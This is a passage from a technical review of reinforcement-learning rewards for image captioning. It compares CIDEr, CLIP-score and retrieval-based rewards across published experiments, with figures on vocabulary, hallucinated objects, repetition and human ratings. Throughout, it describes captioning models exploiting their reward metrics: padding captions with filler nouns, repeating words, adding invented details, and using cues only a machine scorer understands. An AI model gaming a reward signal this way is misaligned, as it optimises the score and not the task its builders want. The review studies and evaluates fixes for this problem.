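Unlike a broken ending, a shrinking vocabulary shows up only across many captions. In *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning*, Honda, Watanabe and Matsumoto (2022) counted the different words that three captioners used over MSCOCO's 5,000 test images. They also gave each caption to a separate retrieval model and recorded how often the model ranked the right photograph first among all 5,000.

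| Captioner | Training | Different words | CIDEr | Right image ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Att2in | cross-entropy only | 689 | 110.7 | 19.0% |
| | reinforcement learning | 445 | 117.4 | 16.3% |
| | then weighted fine-tuning | 1,197 | 104.3 | 20.6% |
| UpDown | cross-entropy only | 878 | 109.2 | 21.8% |
| | reinforcement learning | 577 | 122.7 | 21.1% |
| | then weighted fine-tuning | 1,479 | 101.8 | 26.0% |
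| Transformer | cross-entropy only | 935 | 112.2 | 26.5% |
| | reinforcement learning | 753 | 127.7 | 26.6% |
| | then weighted fine-tuning | 1,776 | 103.1 | 32.5% |

The captioning models could choose from 9,487 words. After reinforcement learning, Att2in and UpDown used about a third fewer distinct words than after cross-entropy training, and the Transformer used a fifth fewer. Captions averaged a little over nine words in every case, so shorter captions don't explain the smaller vocabulary.

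The Transformer gave the same caption to four different photographs. Distinguishing them would have required words such as "tied" and "docked", which the model never produced in the evaluation. It generated 3,433 different captions for the 5,000 images.

Honda and colleagues attribute the loss to peakiness, because the starting model already favours words that are frequent in its training captions. Frequent words do make up a larger share of captions sampled from the trained Transformer than of human captions or captions from a cross-entropy model. But the experiment includes no run with a constant reward, so it doesn't show how much of this shift is due to the algorithm and how much to CIDEr.

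CIDEr gives rare runs of words more weight, but this counters a shift towards common words only when a reference contains the same rare word. If all five people wrote "boat", a caption with "dinghy" loses the match, and the unmatched run lowers its score further because rare runs have more weight. When a captioner can't reliably predict which word people chose, the common one will often score better. The reward therefore probably contributed to the loss of vocabulary as well.

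Honda and colleagues easily restored the lost words. They froze each trained captioner except for its last layer, which turns the network's internal state into scores for the words. They then trained this layer for one pass over the human captions, which took about ten minutes on one graphics processor. The weighted version gave less weight to words the captioner was already confident about and more to the others. All three models then used more than twice as many different words as they had after reinforcement learning. The retrieval model also found the right photograph more often, by 5.9 percentage points for the Transformer, but the Transformer's CIDEr fell by 24.6 points.

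Raters who compared the Transformer's captions on 50 images saw no decline in quality to match the large drop in CIDEr, which suggests that CIDEr is not a reliable guide to quality here. Average correctness was 4.42 out of 5 before fine-tuning and 4.45 after, and average fluency was 4.83 before and 4.84 after. The raters also found the new captions more specific to their pictures. The sample is small, but the raters would probably have noticed a loss of quality in proportion to the drop in CIDEr.

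Honda and colleagues also scored human captions by comparing one reference per image with the others. These got a CIDEr of 88.4, well below any of the trained captioners. People mention different details and choose different words, so a caption limited to the details and words most of them would use can score higher than a typical person's. CIDEr was designed to measure this sort of agreement, so using it as a reward favours generic captions. Scoring 40 points above people therefore doesn't mean a captioner is that much better at describing pictures.

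### Objects that are not in the picture

Generic captions can still be true. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR to measure one way captions can be false, which is by mentioning objects that the photograph doesn't contain. CHAIR covers the 80 kinds of object that MSCOCO's annotators outlined, and uses a list of synonyms so that "player", for instance, counts as a person. An object counts as present if the annotators outlined it or a human caption mentions it. The per-sentence score, CHAIRs, is the share of captions that mention at least one absent object. The per-object score, CHAIRi, is the share of mentioned objects that are absent.

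Rohrbach and colleagues compared five captioners before and after self-critical training on CIDEr. Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021), in *Let there be a clock on the beach*, did the same for UpDown and AoA, a more recent design. They also trained a version of each that received a list of the objects in the picture as extra input. Each cell in the table gives the figure for cross-entropy training first, then the figure for self-critical training.

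| Captioner | Measured by | CIDEr | Captions with an invented object | Invented share of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | Rohrbach and colleagues | 90.8 → 93.0 | 17.7% → 17.7% | 12.6% → 12.9% |
| FC | Rohrbach and colleagues | 95.8 → 103.9 | 15.4% → 14.4% | 11.0% → 10.1% |
| Att2In | Rohrbach and colleagues | 102.0 → 106.7 | 10.8% → 12.2% | 7.9% → 8.4% |
| TopDown | Rohrbach and colleagues | 107.6 → 117.2 | 8.4% → 13.6% | 6.1% → 8.8% |
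| TopDown-BB | Rohrbach and colleagues | 113.7 → 120.6 | 8.3% → 10.4% | 5.9% → 6.9% |
| UpDown | Biten and colleagues | 108.4 → 121.5 | 10.1% → 11.9% | 6.9% → 7.7% |
| UpDown with object list | Biten and colleagues | 112.7 → 124.7 | 6.4% → 5.9% | 4.1% → 3.7% |
| AoA | Biten and colleagues | 111.0 → 127.2 | 9.1% → 9.6% | 6.2% → 6.1% |
| AoA with object list | Biten and colleagues | 110.0 → 119.6 | 7.1% → 7.8% | 4.4% → 4.8% |

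CIDEr rose in all nine cases. The share of captions with an invented object rose in six, stayed level in LRCN, and fell in FC and in UpDown with the object list. The largest increase was in TopDown, where the share went from about one in twelve to more than one in eight while CIDEr improved by almost ten points. Biten and colleagues conclude that self-critical training makes models hallucinate more, which is too strong for their table. The table shows that more hallucination was the more likely outcome for a captioner of this period, and that a higher CIDEr did not rule it out.

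Some of the increases in invented objects depend on how the captioner picks its words after training. Rohrbach and colleagues used beam search, which kept the five most probable partial captions at each step, whereas greedy decoding keeps only one. Beam search reduced invented objects for models trained with cross-entropy but increased them for Att2In after self-critical training, from 10.8% of captions under greedy decoding to 12.2%. Under greedy decoding, this model invented fewer objects than its cross-entropy counterpart.

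CIDEr lowers the score for a wrong noun, but a caption can make up the loss elsewhere. One captioner described a woman talking on a cell phone "while sitting on a bench", though the photograph showed no bench. Its caption scored 87 on CIDEr, while another captioner's "A woman is talking on a cell phone" scored 54. Rohrbach and colleagues also tested blocking TopDown from naming absent objects. For one picture, it then replaced a sentence about a nonexistent cat with a correct one about a bed, a blanket and a pillow, and CIDEr dropped from 69.7 to 52.5.

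Captions without invented objects tended to score higher on CIDEr across whole test sets, but the correlation was weak, at 0.26 for FC, 0.23 for Att2In and 0.19 for TopDown. Under the covariance rule for a KL-penalised optimum, a positive correlation should make training reduce hallucination at first, and more so where the correlation is stronger. The changes in hallucination follow that order, with a decrease in FC, a small increase in Att2In and a large increase in TopDown. This is limited evidence, because there are only three models and the correlations compare captions of different pictures, whereas the rule concerns alternative captions for the same picture. Still, the order is consistent with the idea that rewarding CIDEr does less to keep captions faithful when the captioner already makes few mistakes.

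Invented objects were usually plausible. The most common one in nearly all the models was a dining table, often after words such as "sitting" or "top". A fluent caption needs a noun after "sitting on top of a", and "table" is a safe guess about what people wrote. Models that hallucinated more also tended to make the mistakes expected of a program that predicts each word from the preceding words alone, without the picture. On average, the invented object was the sixth word in captions of about nine words. Hallucination showed no clear link with average caption length in these captions, though CHAIR does depend on length when texts are longer.

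Another model in the comparison was trained to fool a second network, which was itself trained to distinguish the model's captions from human ones. Compared with its cross-entropy counterpart, its CIDEr was lower (79.3 versus 100.4), but so was the share of its captions with an invented object (8.2% versus 10.7%). Earlier human ratings had found the two models' captions about equally good. Ranking the models by CIDEr would have hidden the drop in invented objects.

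Rohrbach and colleagues also asked people to rate captions for 500 images. CIDEr alone had a correlation of 0.28 with the ratings, and adding a term for the absence of invented objects raised it to 0.32. This modest gain means that people were reacting to something CIDEr partly missed.

### What replaced CIDEr

*Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) still used CIDEr as the reward for self-critical training, which came after cross-entropy training, on the grounds that CIDEr agrees with human judgement better than other caption scores do. By then other researchers wanted captions several sentences long, for which CIDEr is unreliable.

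Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025), in *The Devil is in the EOS*, tested captioners on three sets of detailed human descriptions. Three ordinary captioners had CIDEr scores between 17 and 22 on the set whose descriptions averaged 26 words, below 2 on the set averaging 45 words, and 0.00 on the set averaging 136 words. A model built for detailed description scored only 2.23 on the longest set, although it did much better than the others on a metric that compares the objects, attributes and relations in the two texts. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva attribute the fall in CIDEr to the growing number of n-grams that can fail to match. If their version of CIDEr included the length penalty, that alone would explain the fall, since the penalty reduces the similarity score of a caption 30 words shorter than its reference to about four millionths of its value.

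Models can learn to write long descriptions through supervised training on long captions written by people or larger models. Researchers who kept using reinforcement learning replaced the word-overlap reward with one based on the CLIP score, on how well a retrieval model finds the right picture, or on how well a question-answering system answers questions about the picture from the caption alone. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva warn that each of these rewards allows its own shortcuts.

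## Captions rewarded for matching the image

Rewarding a captioner with the CLIP score instead of CIDEr gives it credit for correct details that the human references leave out. Captioners trained this way name more of what is in a photograph, and a retrieval model picks the right picture from their captions about twice as often. They also repeat words and end captions with strings of nouns unrelated to the picture. Researchers have since tried several fixes, most of which removed one fault more thoroughly than another.

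### How CLIP scores a caption

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that does the same for a text. The CLIP score of a caption *c* for an image *I* depends on the angle between the two vectors:

$$\text{CLIP-S}(I,c)=2.5\cdot\max\bigl(\cos(v_I,v_c),\,0\bigr)$$

The factor of 2.5 only stretches the result to a convenient range. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) proposed this score for evaluating captions without reference captions. It agrees with human ratings better than CIDEr does, which made it an obvious candidate for a reward.

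CLIP's developers trained it on 400 million image–text pairs from the web. Each training step takes a batch of pairs, computes the similarity of every image to every text, and adjusts both networks so that each image is most similar to its own text. The wrong texts for an image are those paired with other images in the batch, so CLIP can tell "a brown dog sleeps on a red sofa" from a caption about a bus by the words "dog" and "sofa" alone. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) argue in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* that CLIP can do well in training while largely ignoring word order, because a batch hardly ever contains the same words in a scrambled order. Batches also hardly ever contain a copy of the correct caption with "sofa" repeated three times, so CLIP can do well without learning to score such repetition lower.

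Word order affects the score CLIP gives a caption, but not by much. Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled all the words in the human captions for MSCOCO's test images. CLIP ranked the right image first for 30.1% of the intact captions and 20.5% of the shuffled ones. It picked the original caption from five orderings of the same words 46% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

Adding a correct noun affects the score more than shuffling the words does. In *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*, Ahmadi and Agrawal (2023) scored simple captions that listed one, two or three objects from a picture. The average scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, were 0.449, 0.512 and 0.561. Shuffling the three-object captions lowered their average to 0.540, still above the average for intact two-object captions. The formula also has no length term, so a policy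 trained on this score gains more from adding another correct noun than from keeping the sentence in order.

### Five rewards compared

Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, trained one captioner with several rewards. The captioner feeds image features from a CLIP network into a transformer with six encoder and six decoder layers. They trained it with cross-entropy for 15 passes over the MSCOCO training data, then for another 25 with each reward. For the reward stage they used self-critical training, but reinforced captions from beam search instead of random sampling.

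| Training | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | CLIP score | Right image ranked first | Background words | Object words | Relation words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32.5 | 110.3 | 0.758 | 21.8% | 11.6 | 13.0 | 19.8 |
| CIDEr | 38.2 | 124.9 | 0.759 | 20.9% | 13.1 | 23.1 | 22.4 |
| CLIP score | 6.2 | 11.2 | 0.860 | 42.5% | 20.8 | 26.4 | 24.9 |
| CIDEr and CLIP score | 37.7 | 124.6 | 0.772 | 24.4% | 13.0 | 23.4 | 21.7 |
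| CLIP score and grammar | 16.9 | 71.0 | 0.793 | 35.8% | 21.8 | 25.5 | 27.5 |

BLEU-4 is BLEU computed on runs of up to four words. For the retrieval column, a CLIP model ranked the test images by their similarity to each caption. The last three columns use FineCapEval, a new set of 1,000 images for which five people each wrote phrases about the background, the objects and the relations between them. These columns show the average percentage of a phrase's words that appear in the caption.

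The pure CLIP reward nearly doubled retrieval, to well above the 29.5% for human captions, but BLEU-4 and CIDEr collapsed. Adding CIDEr to the CLIP score prevented the collapse but lost most of the retrieval gain, perhaps because CIDEr varies more from caption to caption and so dominates the sum.

### The airport caption

One test photograph shows planes through an airport window. The captioner trained on CIDEr described it as "a window of an airport with planes on the runway". The captioner trained on the CLIP score wrote 20 words, which fall into four parts:

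- "several rows of planes parked outside a terminal" would be a good caption by itself, and more specific than the other one.
- "window area" names something that two of the five references also mention, but it breaks the sentence. "Area" adds almost no information, yet it appears in four of the seven captions that Cho and colleagues print for this reward.
- "with fog outside a terminal window" may add a correct detail, since one reference mentions wet tarmac. It then repeats a four-word run from earlier in the caption.
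- "motion position area motionn" describes nothing, and the last word is misspelled.

All seven printed captions contain "motion", "stance" or "position", usually at the end. A picture of boats gets "ear motion", and one of a cyclist beside a commuter train gets "motion stance ear stance". These words can't be describing such different pictures. They might raise the CLIP score of almost any caption, or they might be harmless filler that training reinforced because the whole caption gets a single score. Deleting the endings and scoring the captions again, as Guo and colleagues did for CIDEr, would distinguish the two explanations.

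Six of the seven captions are 20 words long and the other has 19. One breaks off at a lone "p". The captioner probably wrote until it hit a length limit, because nothing in the reward favored stopping sooner.

### Evidence that the captions got worse

Low overlap with the reference captions doesn't prove that a caption is badly formed. Only one of the 19 two-word runs in the airport caption occurs in the references, compared with five of nine for the CIDEr-trained caption, but even the airport caption's well-formed opening has only one match in seven. Cho and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to correct details missing from the references, such as a blue sign outside a restaurant. *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training* (2024) gives a more extreme case. ShareGPT4V, a large model that writes long, detailed descriptions, gets a BLEU-4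 of 3.6 and a CIDEr of 0.0 on MSCOCO, lower than the CLIP-trained captioner on both.

Measures that don't use references are more convincing. Another captioner in the same paper was trained on the CLIP score, and 99.2% of its captions ended in a preposition, a conjunction or a determiner such as "a", up from 0.3% after cross-entropy training. With image features from a larger CLIP network, the share was 34.8%, so the form of the damage varies considerably between runs with the same kind of reward.

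People also disliked the captions. In *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization*, Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues (2024) compared Cho and colleagues' two CLIP-trained captioners with their own system, DiCO, on 1,000 images. Raters chose the caption that would be more helpful to someone who couldn't see the picture. They preferred the pure CLIP captioner to DiCO in 11.2% of comparisons and the version with the grammar reward in 41.3%, with ties counting as half. For correctness, which covered both grammar and consistency with the image, the figures were 17.9% and 36.7%. The two captioners have the same architecture, which suggests that the reward caused the gap between them. The test didn't include the cross-entropy model, so it doesn't show how far the pure CLIP captioner had fallen below its starting point.

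### What retrieval says about faithfulness

A caption that retrieves its own photograph must contain something that fits that photograph better than thousands of others. The FineCapEval figures, which don't depend on CLIP, also indicate a real gain in content, with twice as many object words as after cross-entropy training. But they favour long captions, because extra words aren't penalised. Honda and colleagues tested the released version trained with the grammar reward and found it better at distinguishing pictures than the CIDEr-trained version.

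A caption can identify its image and still describe it incorrectly. All five reference captions for one photograph describe a single elephant, but the CLIP-trained model's caption begins "two adult adult and baby elephant near a tree". The extra elephants may have little effect on retrieval if few other test images show an elephant near a tree.

CLIP is weak at detecting wrong details in captions. Ahmadi and Agrawal made 38,383 pairs of captions from questions about images, using the correct answer in one caption and a model's wrong answer in the other. The CLIP score did not rank the correct caption first in 46% of pairs, while people failed to do so in 15.4% of a sample. For questions beginning "how many", wrong captions scored slightly higher on average than correct ones. Another test used a picture of a giraffe on brown grass, for which "The color of the grass is giraffe" scored 0.736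 and the true caption scored 0.405.

The retrieval model in Cho and colleagues' experiment is itself a CLIP model, so it probably shares the weaknesses that the captioner was rewarded for exploiting. A count of invented objects, like the CHAIR score that Rohrbach and colleagues applied to CIDEr-trained captioners, would be better evidence of faithfulness.

### Adding a grammar score

Cho and colleagues' repair was to teach CLIP's text network what damaged captions look like. They took human captions and damaged each in one of five ways, chosen at random:

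- copying a run of up to three words and inserting it elsewhere, up to three times
- deleting a run of up to three words, which cuts the caption short if the run is at the end
- inserting up to three random words
- replacing up to three words with random ones
- shuffling all the words

A small network, the grammar head, takes CLIP's text vector and estimates the probability *g* that the caption is undamaged. Cho and colleagues trained the head and the text network together, while keeping CLIP's original matching objective and leaving the image network unchanged. The new reward is

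$$R(I,c)=2\cdot\text{CLIP-S}(I,c)+g(c)$$

The weights help explain why this worked. Pure CLIP training had raised the average CLIP score by about 0.1, which adds about 0.2 to this sum, whereas a caption can lose up to 1 if the head detects that it is damaged. Garbling a caption therefore no longer raises the total reward, as long as the head detects it.

CIDEr recovered from 11.2 to 71.0, and retrieval stayed at 35.8%, still higher than for the human captions. The new captioner also had the highest CIDEr of the five on FineCapEval's detailed reference captions, at 19.3 compared with 13.9 for the pure CLIP reward. The airport caption became "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal".

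In a preference test, ten people compared captions for 50 images on each of five criteria. Overall, they preferred the grammar-rewarded captions to the CIDEr-trained ones by 51.0% to 30.8%, and the rest were ties. They also preferred them to the cross-entropy captions, by 49.0% to 41.8%, but that margin is 36 judgements in 500 and could be due to chance. The advantage was clearest for attributes such as colour (57.2% to 36.8%) and almost absent for relations between objects (44.6% to 44.2%). Cho and colleagues describe a strong preference on all criteria, which overstates the comparison with cross-entropy. The test also left out the pure CLIP captioner, so it doesn't show how much the grammar score helped.

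Most of the remaining mistakes are errors of meaning. The captions describe planes parked on the terminal, a lone zebra "standing together", and a person "walking on a bike". The grammar head removed the garbling, but it can't check captions against the image because its only input is text. The captioner can still exploit CLIP's weakness at telling which object is doing what.

### Training on the captioner's own failures

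Captions damaged by hand may not resemble the bad captions that a policy learns to write. In *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024) therefore collected bad captions from trained models. They first trained captioners on the CLIP score and on PAC-S, a variant fine-tuned on cleaner captions, and let the captioners' output degenerate. They then fine-tuned CLIP again, including two of these bad captions per image among the negative examples. Matching the nouns was no longer enough, because CLIP was now trained to score a human caption above a caption of the same image that ended in "area area area". They used the resulting score, Self-Cap, as the reward for a new captioner.

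The table compares this method with the others, using captioners that all take image features from the same type of CLIP network. It also includes DiCO, which uses the ordinary CLIP score but restrains the captioner in another way. Repetition counts are averages per caption, and even a normal caption repeats one or two words, such as "a".

| Training | CIDEr | Repeated words | Repeated two-word runs | Right image ranked first |
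|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 109.8 | 1.52 | 0.11 | 21.2% |
| CIDEr | 126.8 | 1.38 | 0.05 | 19.8% |
| CLIP score | 3.1 | 11.76 | 5.17 | 36.9% |
| PAC-S | 32.2 | 5.45 | 1.59 | 44.3% |
| CLIP score, Cho and colleagues | 11.2 | 5.62 | 1.54 | 43.2% |
| CLIP score and grammar, Cho and colleagues | 71.2 | 1.54 | 0.10 | 35.3% |
| Self-Cap | 72.0 | 2.71 | 0.50 | 37.7% |
| DiCO with CLIP score | 78.9 | 1.58 | 0.14 | 37.5% |

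Self-Cap removed most of the repetition, but its captions still had nearly 80% more repeated words than those of the cross-entropy model. The grammar head reduced repetition to about the starting level. Its better result is a little surprising, since Self-Cap was trained on real failures and the grammar head only on artificial ones. One likely reason is that the grammar head adds a separate term to the reward, whereas Self-Cap combines grammar and content in one similarity score.

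In Self-Cap, real failures worked better than artificial ones for training the reward model. With a different image network, training the reward model only on hand-damaged captions led to a CIDEr of 41.2, about the same as plain PAC-S. Training it on real failures led to 81.4, and adding the hand-damaged captions lowered this to 60.4. These comparisons use CIDEr and don't include repetition counts.

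Self-Cap's bad examples came from earlier captioners, and its reward model stayed fixed while the new captioner trained. The reward model could therefore detect the old faults, but it had no examples of any new ones the captioner developed. Repeating the process with the latest captions might remove more of the repetition, and would follow Pang and colleagues' general advice on learned rewards.

Replacing the CLIP score with PAC-S++, the reward proposed in *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training*, cut the share of captions with bad endings from 99.2% to 0.7% but fixed repetition only partly. Repeated words fell from 12.2 to 5.1 per caption, still more than three times the 1.5 of the cross-entropy model. *Multimodal Knowledge Alignment with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained the language model GPT-2 on CLIP similarity, adding an explicit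 penalty for repetition and a reward for text to which a language model assigns high probability. The likelihood reward should also discourage kinds of garbling that the repetition penalty doesn't cover.

DiCO uses the CLIP score as its reward without modifying it. For each image, the captioner generates five captions by beam search. Training then makes the caption with the highest CLIP score more probable relative to the other four, measuring each change against the starting model's probabilities. The method is derived from the exponential formula for KL-penalised training and keeps that formula's parameter β.

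The result suggests that the garbling was mostly unnecessary. With the same CLIP score as its target, DiCO matched the retrieval of ordinary self-critical training (37.5% and 36.9%) with about as little repetition as the cross-entropy model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of staying close to the starting model, because DiCO also learns from rankings instead of raw scores. But when Moratelli and colleagues loosened this constraint by lowering β, the image-match scores rose and CIDEr fell, as one would expect if the captioner could still exploit the CLIP score. Like a KL penalty, the constraint probably does less to prevent fluent falsehoods, such as an extra elephant, than to prevent garbling.

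## Captions trained to identify an image

CLIP-trained captions helped a retrieval model find the right photograph, but that doesn't mean they would help a person. *Communication breakdown* (Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2022) reports that a retrieval model and people got very different results from the same captions. The captioner had never been rewarded for retrieval, so such training did not cause the gap. A year later, several of the same researchers trained captioners to help a retrieval model pick out an image. The captions became less like the human references, but people found them more useful.

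### Captions that only a machine can use

The 2022 experiment used ImageCoDe, a dataset of sets of ten nearly identical frames from one video scene, with one frame in each set as the target. The human caption writers saw all ten frames and had to distinguish the target from the rest. The captioner, ClipCap, which joins a CLIP image network to GPT-2, received only the target frame and produced an ordinary description.

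The human captions averaged 23.2 tokens and the machine captions 11.4. People also used a higher proportion of adjectives and function words, and a larger share of their vocabulary occurred only once. Words typical of the human captions included "visible", "left", "not" and "but", while those typical of the machine captions were "people", "woman", "table" and "food".

The task exaggerates this contrast. To distinguish two adjacent frames, one person wrote that a blue backpack was hardly visible, a detail few people would mention when describing the picture by itself. So 23.2 tokens is a poor standard for human captions in general.

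A CLIP retrieval model picked the right frame for 27.9% of the machine captions and 17.4% of the human ones, compared with 10% for guessing. To test people, Dessì and colleagues used all 522 sets in which the model had picked the right frame from the machine caption, and another 522 in which it hadn't.

| Who picked the frame | Correct with human captions | Correct with machine captions |
|---|---|---|
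| People | 54.3% | 12.8% |
| CLIP retrieval model | 16.3% | 50.0% |

The model's 50.0% follows from this choice of sets, so 27.9% is the better estimate of its general accuracy. But that choice doesn't explain why people did so badly. The model picked the right image from half of these captions, while people got only about 29 more of the 1,044 sets right than they would have by guessing.

Many of the machine captions were vague or wrong, such as "A person holding a water bottle with a dog in it". Dessì and colleagues don't know how the model found the right frame from such descriptions. One possible explanation is that the captioner and the retrieval model share some errors because both use CLIP image networks. If both networks encode a blurred shape as something like a dog, the word "dog" could lead the retrieval model to that frame even though no person would see a dog there.

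A caption can therefore contain cues that help the scorer identify the image but mean nothing to a person. If training rewards retrieval, it may reinforce these cues along with real details, since both would raise the reward.

### The identification game

Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, made retrieval the reward. Their method, DiscriTune, repeats four steps:

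1. The captioner writes a caption *c* for a target image *i*.
2. A CLIP retrieval model computes a match score *m* between the caption and each of 100 images, namely the target and a set *D* of 99 others drawn at random.
3. A softmax turns the 100 match scores into probabilities, and the reward is the logarithm of the target's probability.
4. REINFORCE updates the captioner, with a running average of past rewards as the baseline. The retrieval model stays frozen, meaning that its parameters never change.

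$$R(c,i,D)=\log\frac{e^{m(c,i)}}{\sum_{i'\in D\cup\{i\}}e^{m(c,i')}}$$

A caption that fits all 100 images equally well gets a reward of log(1/100), or about −4.6. One that gives the target a probability of one half gets −0.69, and the maximum is 0. Because the reward is never positive, the baseline is essential. In a trial without one, retrieval accuracy ended at only 34.3%.

The comparison with other images changes which words raise the reward. If a filler word adds the same amount to the match with every image, that amount cancels out of the fraction and the reward stays the same, whereas the pure CLIP reward would rise. A correct detail that most of the other images lack, such as a sofa's red color, raises the reward.

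Dessì and colleagues applied this method to two versions of ClipCap, one trained on MSCOCO and the other on Conceptual Captions. Conceptual Captions is a collection of about three million web images with their alt text, the text that a web page attaches to an image. Its compilers replaced names of people and places with general terms such as "tourist attraction". DiscriTune itself used only the images. The table shows the results on Conceptual Captions.

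| Captions | CIDEr | Right image picked by CLIP, from 100 random images | Right image picked by people, from 10 similar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human (alt text) | – | 81.6% | 42.8% |
| ClipCap before tuning | 87.2 | 82.5% | 36.2% |
| ClipCap after DiscriTune | 55.3 | 94.4% | 47.6% |

CIDEr fell by more than a third after tuning, but people identified the image more often. Across 500 sets of images, they made 57 more correct choices with the tuned captions than with the untuned ones, a difference too large to put down to chance. They also made 24 more correct choices with the tuned captions than with the human ones. Dessì and colleagues call this lead solid, but it could be due to chance.

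A partly false caption could still help a participant find the right image. For one picture of a cartoon avatar, the tuned captioner's caption wrongly mentioned a bird but also mentioned a pink nose, and the participant chose correctly.

Tuning raised the retrieval model's accuracy on ImageCoDe's video frames from 26.8% to 36.2%. Dessì and colleagues suggest using the method where distinctions are this fine. But they didn't repeat that test with people, and the 2022 experiment had used the same dataset to show that the model's success can be weak evidence of whether people can use a caption.

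### Colours in place of "musical"

To see how the wording had changed, Dessì and colleagues listed the ten adjectives most strongly associated with each kind of caption on Conceptual Captions.

| Captions | Most typical adjectives |
|---|---|
| Human | new, other, musical, outdoor, small, long, big, low, large, beautiful |
| ClipCap before tuning | young, old, biological, close, white, trendy, digital, funny, aerial, general |
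| ClipCap after DiscriTune | red, green, blue, black, pink, colorful, yellow, denim, purple, high |

Of the ten adjectives that set the tuned captions apart from the others, seven are colour names and an eighth is "colorful". The nouns changed in a similar way, with "forest", "dress", "garden" and "lake" in place of "view", "illustration", "premiere" and "artist". "Musical" may suit a page that sells instruments, but a colour is easier to check against ten pictures. The adjective lists don't show whether adjectives became more common or whether the colours were correct.

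Scores on other datasets are better evidence that the captions improved. The table gives CIDEr scores before and after tuning. Flickr is another set of photographs with human captions, and nocaps tests captioners on kinds of objects that aren't in MSCOCO. Concadia separates descriptions, which are meant to replace an image, from captions, which accompany one.

| Tested on | ClipCap trained on MSCOCO | ClipCap trained on Conceptual Captions |
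|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO | 108.6 → 105.4 | 37.0 → 53.2 |
| Conceptual Captions | 23.7 → 28.0 | 87.2 → 55.3 |
| Flickr | 41.7 → 44.8 | 27.6 → 36.4 |
| nocaps, some new objects | 69.7 → 70.6 | 30.5 → 46.5 |
| nocaps, only new objects | 51.7 → 57.1 | 36.6 → 54.0 |
| Concadia descriptions | 15.0 → 16.7 | 12.8 → 17.2 |
| Concadia captions | 4.4 → 5.6 | 9.2 → 9.4 |

Each captioner's CIDEr score fell only on the dataset whose captions it had learned to imitate. Scores rose in the other 12 comparisons, which would be hard to explain if tuning had garbled the text. On Concadia, the version trained on alt text gained 4.4 points on descriptions but only 0.2 on captions, so the style shifted mainly towards that of text written to replace an image.

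The method also worked on BLIP, a captioner that doesn't use a CLIP image network. BLIP's CIDEr on Flickr rose from 70.6 to 74.8, so a network shared between captioner and retrieval model can't be the whole explanation. The benefit was smaller for CaMEL, whose earlier training had included a CIDEr reward. CaMEL lost 10.9 points on MSCOCO and gained only 0.7 on Flickr.

### Why this drift helped readers

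The quality of the references probably matters most. One picture's alt text was "digital art selected for the #", and the untuned captioner reproduced it exactly. The tuned one wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars", which shares almost nothing with the reference and is far more useful. People wrote MSCOCO's captions to describe the pictures, so departing from them had less benefit, and CIDEr fell by only 3 points on that dataset.

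Scoring captions relative to other images may explain the absence of filler, but there is little evidence for this. When Dessì and colleagues rewarded plain image–caption similarity instead, retrieval accuracy on Flickr was 85.2%, compared with 86.2% for the relative reward. They don't report how fluent the captions from the similarity reward were. Across their experiments, they noticed no repetition or ungrammatical text, which they credit to starting with fluent models.

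Generation also stopped at the first full stop or after 40 tokens, which left little room for filler, and most captions were much shorter than the limit. The limit alone can't have kept them from degenerating, because captions from the model trained on the pure CLIP reward degenerated within about 20 words. More likely, the starting model had already learned to end its sentences, and training didn't change it enough to undo that.

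Training moved slowly because the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was only 0.0000001. The objective has no KL penalty, but small steps and an early stop can also keep a policy near its starting model. Gaur, Singh and Tapaswi (2024), in *No Detail Left Behind*, tested what happens when training goes on for longer. They used the same reward and the same type of captioner on MSCOCO, and after the usual 20 passes over the data their results were good:

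- CIDEr went from 107.8 to 108.2, and retrieval from 100 images rose from 76.5% to 83.7%.
- The captioner mentioned fewer objects that weren't in the picture.
- The number of different words that it used at least five times on the test images rose from 428 to 689. Training on CIDEr had shrunk the vocabulary of other captioners.

Over 100 passes, retrieval improved by 7.9 points but CIDEr fell by 15.4, and the captioner increasingly invented objects and attributes. Dessì and colleagues had argued that moving away from the references was desirable. Gaur and colleagues agree only in part, because some of the movement in their longer run was false details. The covariance rule for optimised rewards allows for such a reversal. The captioner can easily raise the reward by adding correct details that it already tends to produce. Once it has used those, adding plausible guesses may be the next easiest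 way.

Making the game harder raises accuracy further but also moves the captions further from human-written ones. Gaur and colleagues replaced the random images with very similar ones and trained the captioner's image network as well. Accuracy at picking the target from three near-identical images rose to 67.2%, from 53.3% with the ordinary game, but CIDEr, which measures similarity to human-written captions, fell from 108.2 to 84.2. Training the image network also led the captioner to attach details to the wrong object, a mistake that CLIP hardly penalises. For example, one caption described a train as red when the red object was a forklift.

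The starting model made a large difference here too. Gaur and colleagues also trained a captioner on richer captions, which a language model had compiled from each image's five human captions and a machine description. For this captioner, the harder game raised CIDEr slightly, from 27.8 to 29.7, and accuracy on the near-identical images still rose from 59.1% to 65.2%. The captioner presumably had more true details available and less need to guess.

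Researchers are still trying to make captions more detailed without introducing false details. *Re³Cap* (2026) compares what a search returns for an image with what it returns for the caption, and treats differences as signs of invented or missing details. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) notes that asking for more detail can increase hallucination. It trains a captioner's internal representation to match a frozen encoding of the image.

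### A heavier identification reward

An earlier experiment varied the weight of the identification reward directly. Luo, Price and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions*, used self-critical training on MSCOCO with the reward

$$R(c,I)=\text{CIDEr}(c)-\lambda\,L(c,I)$$

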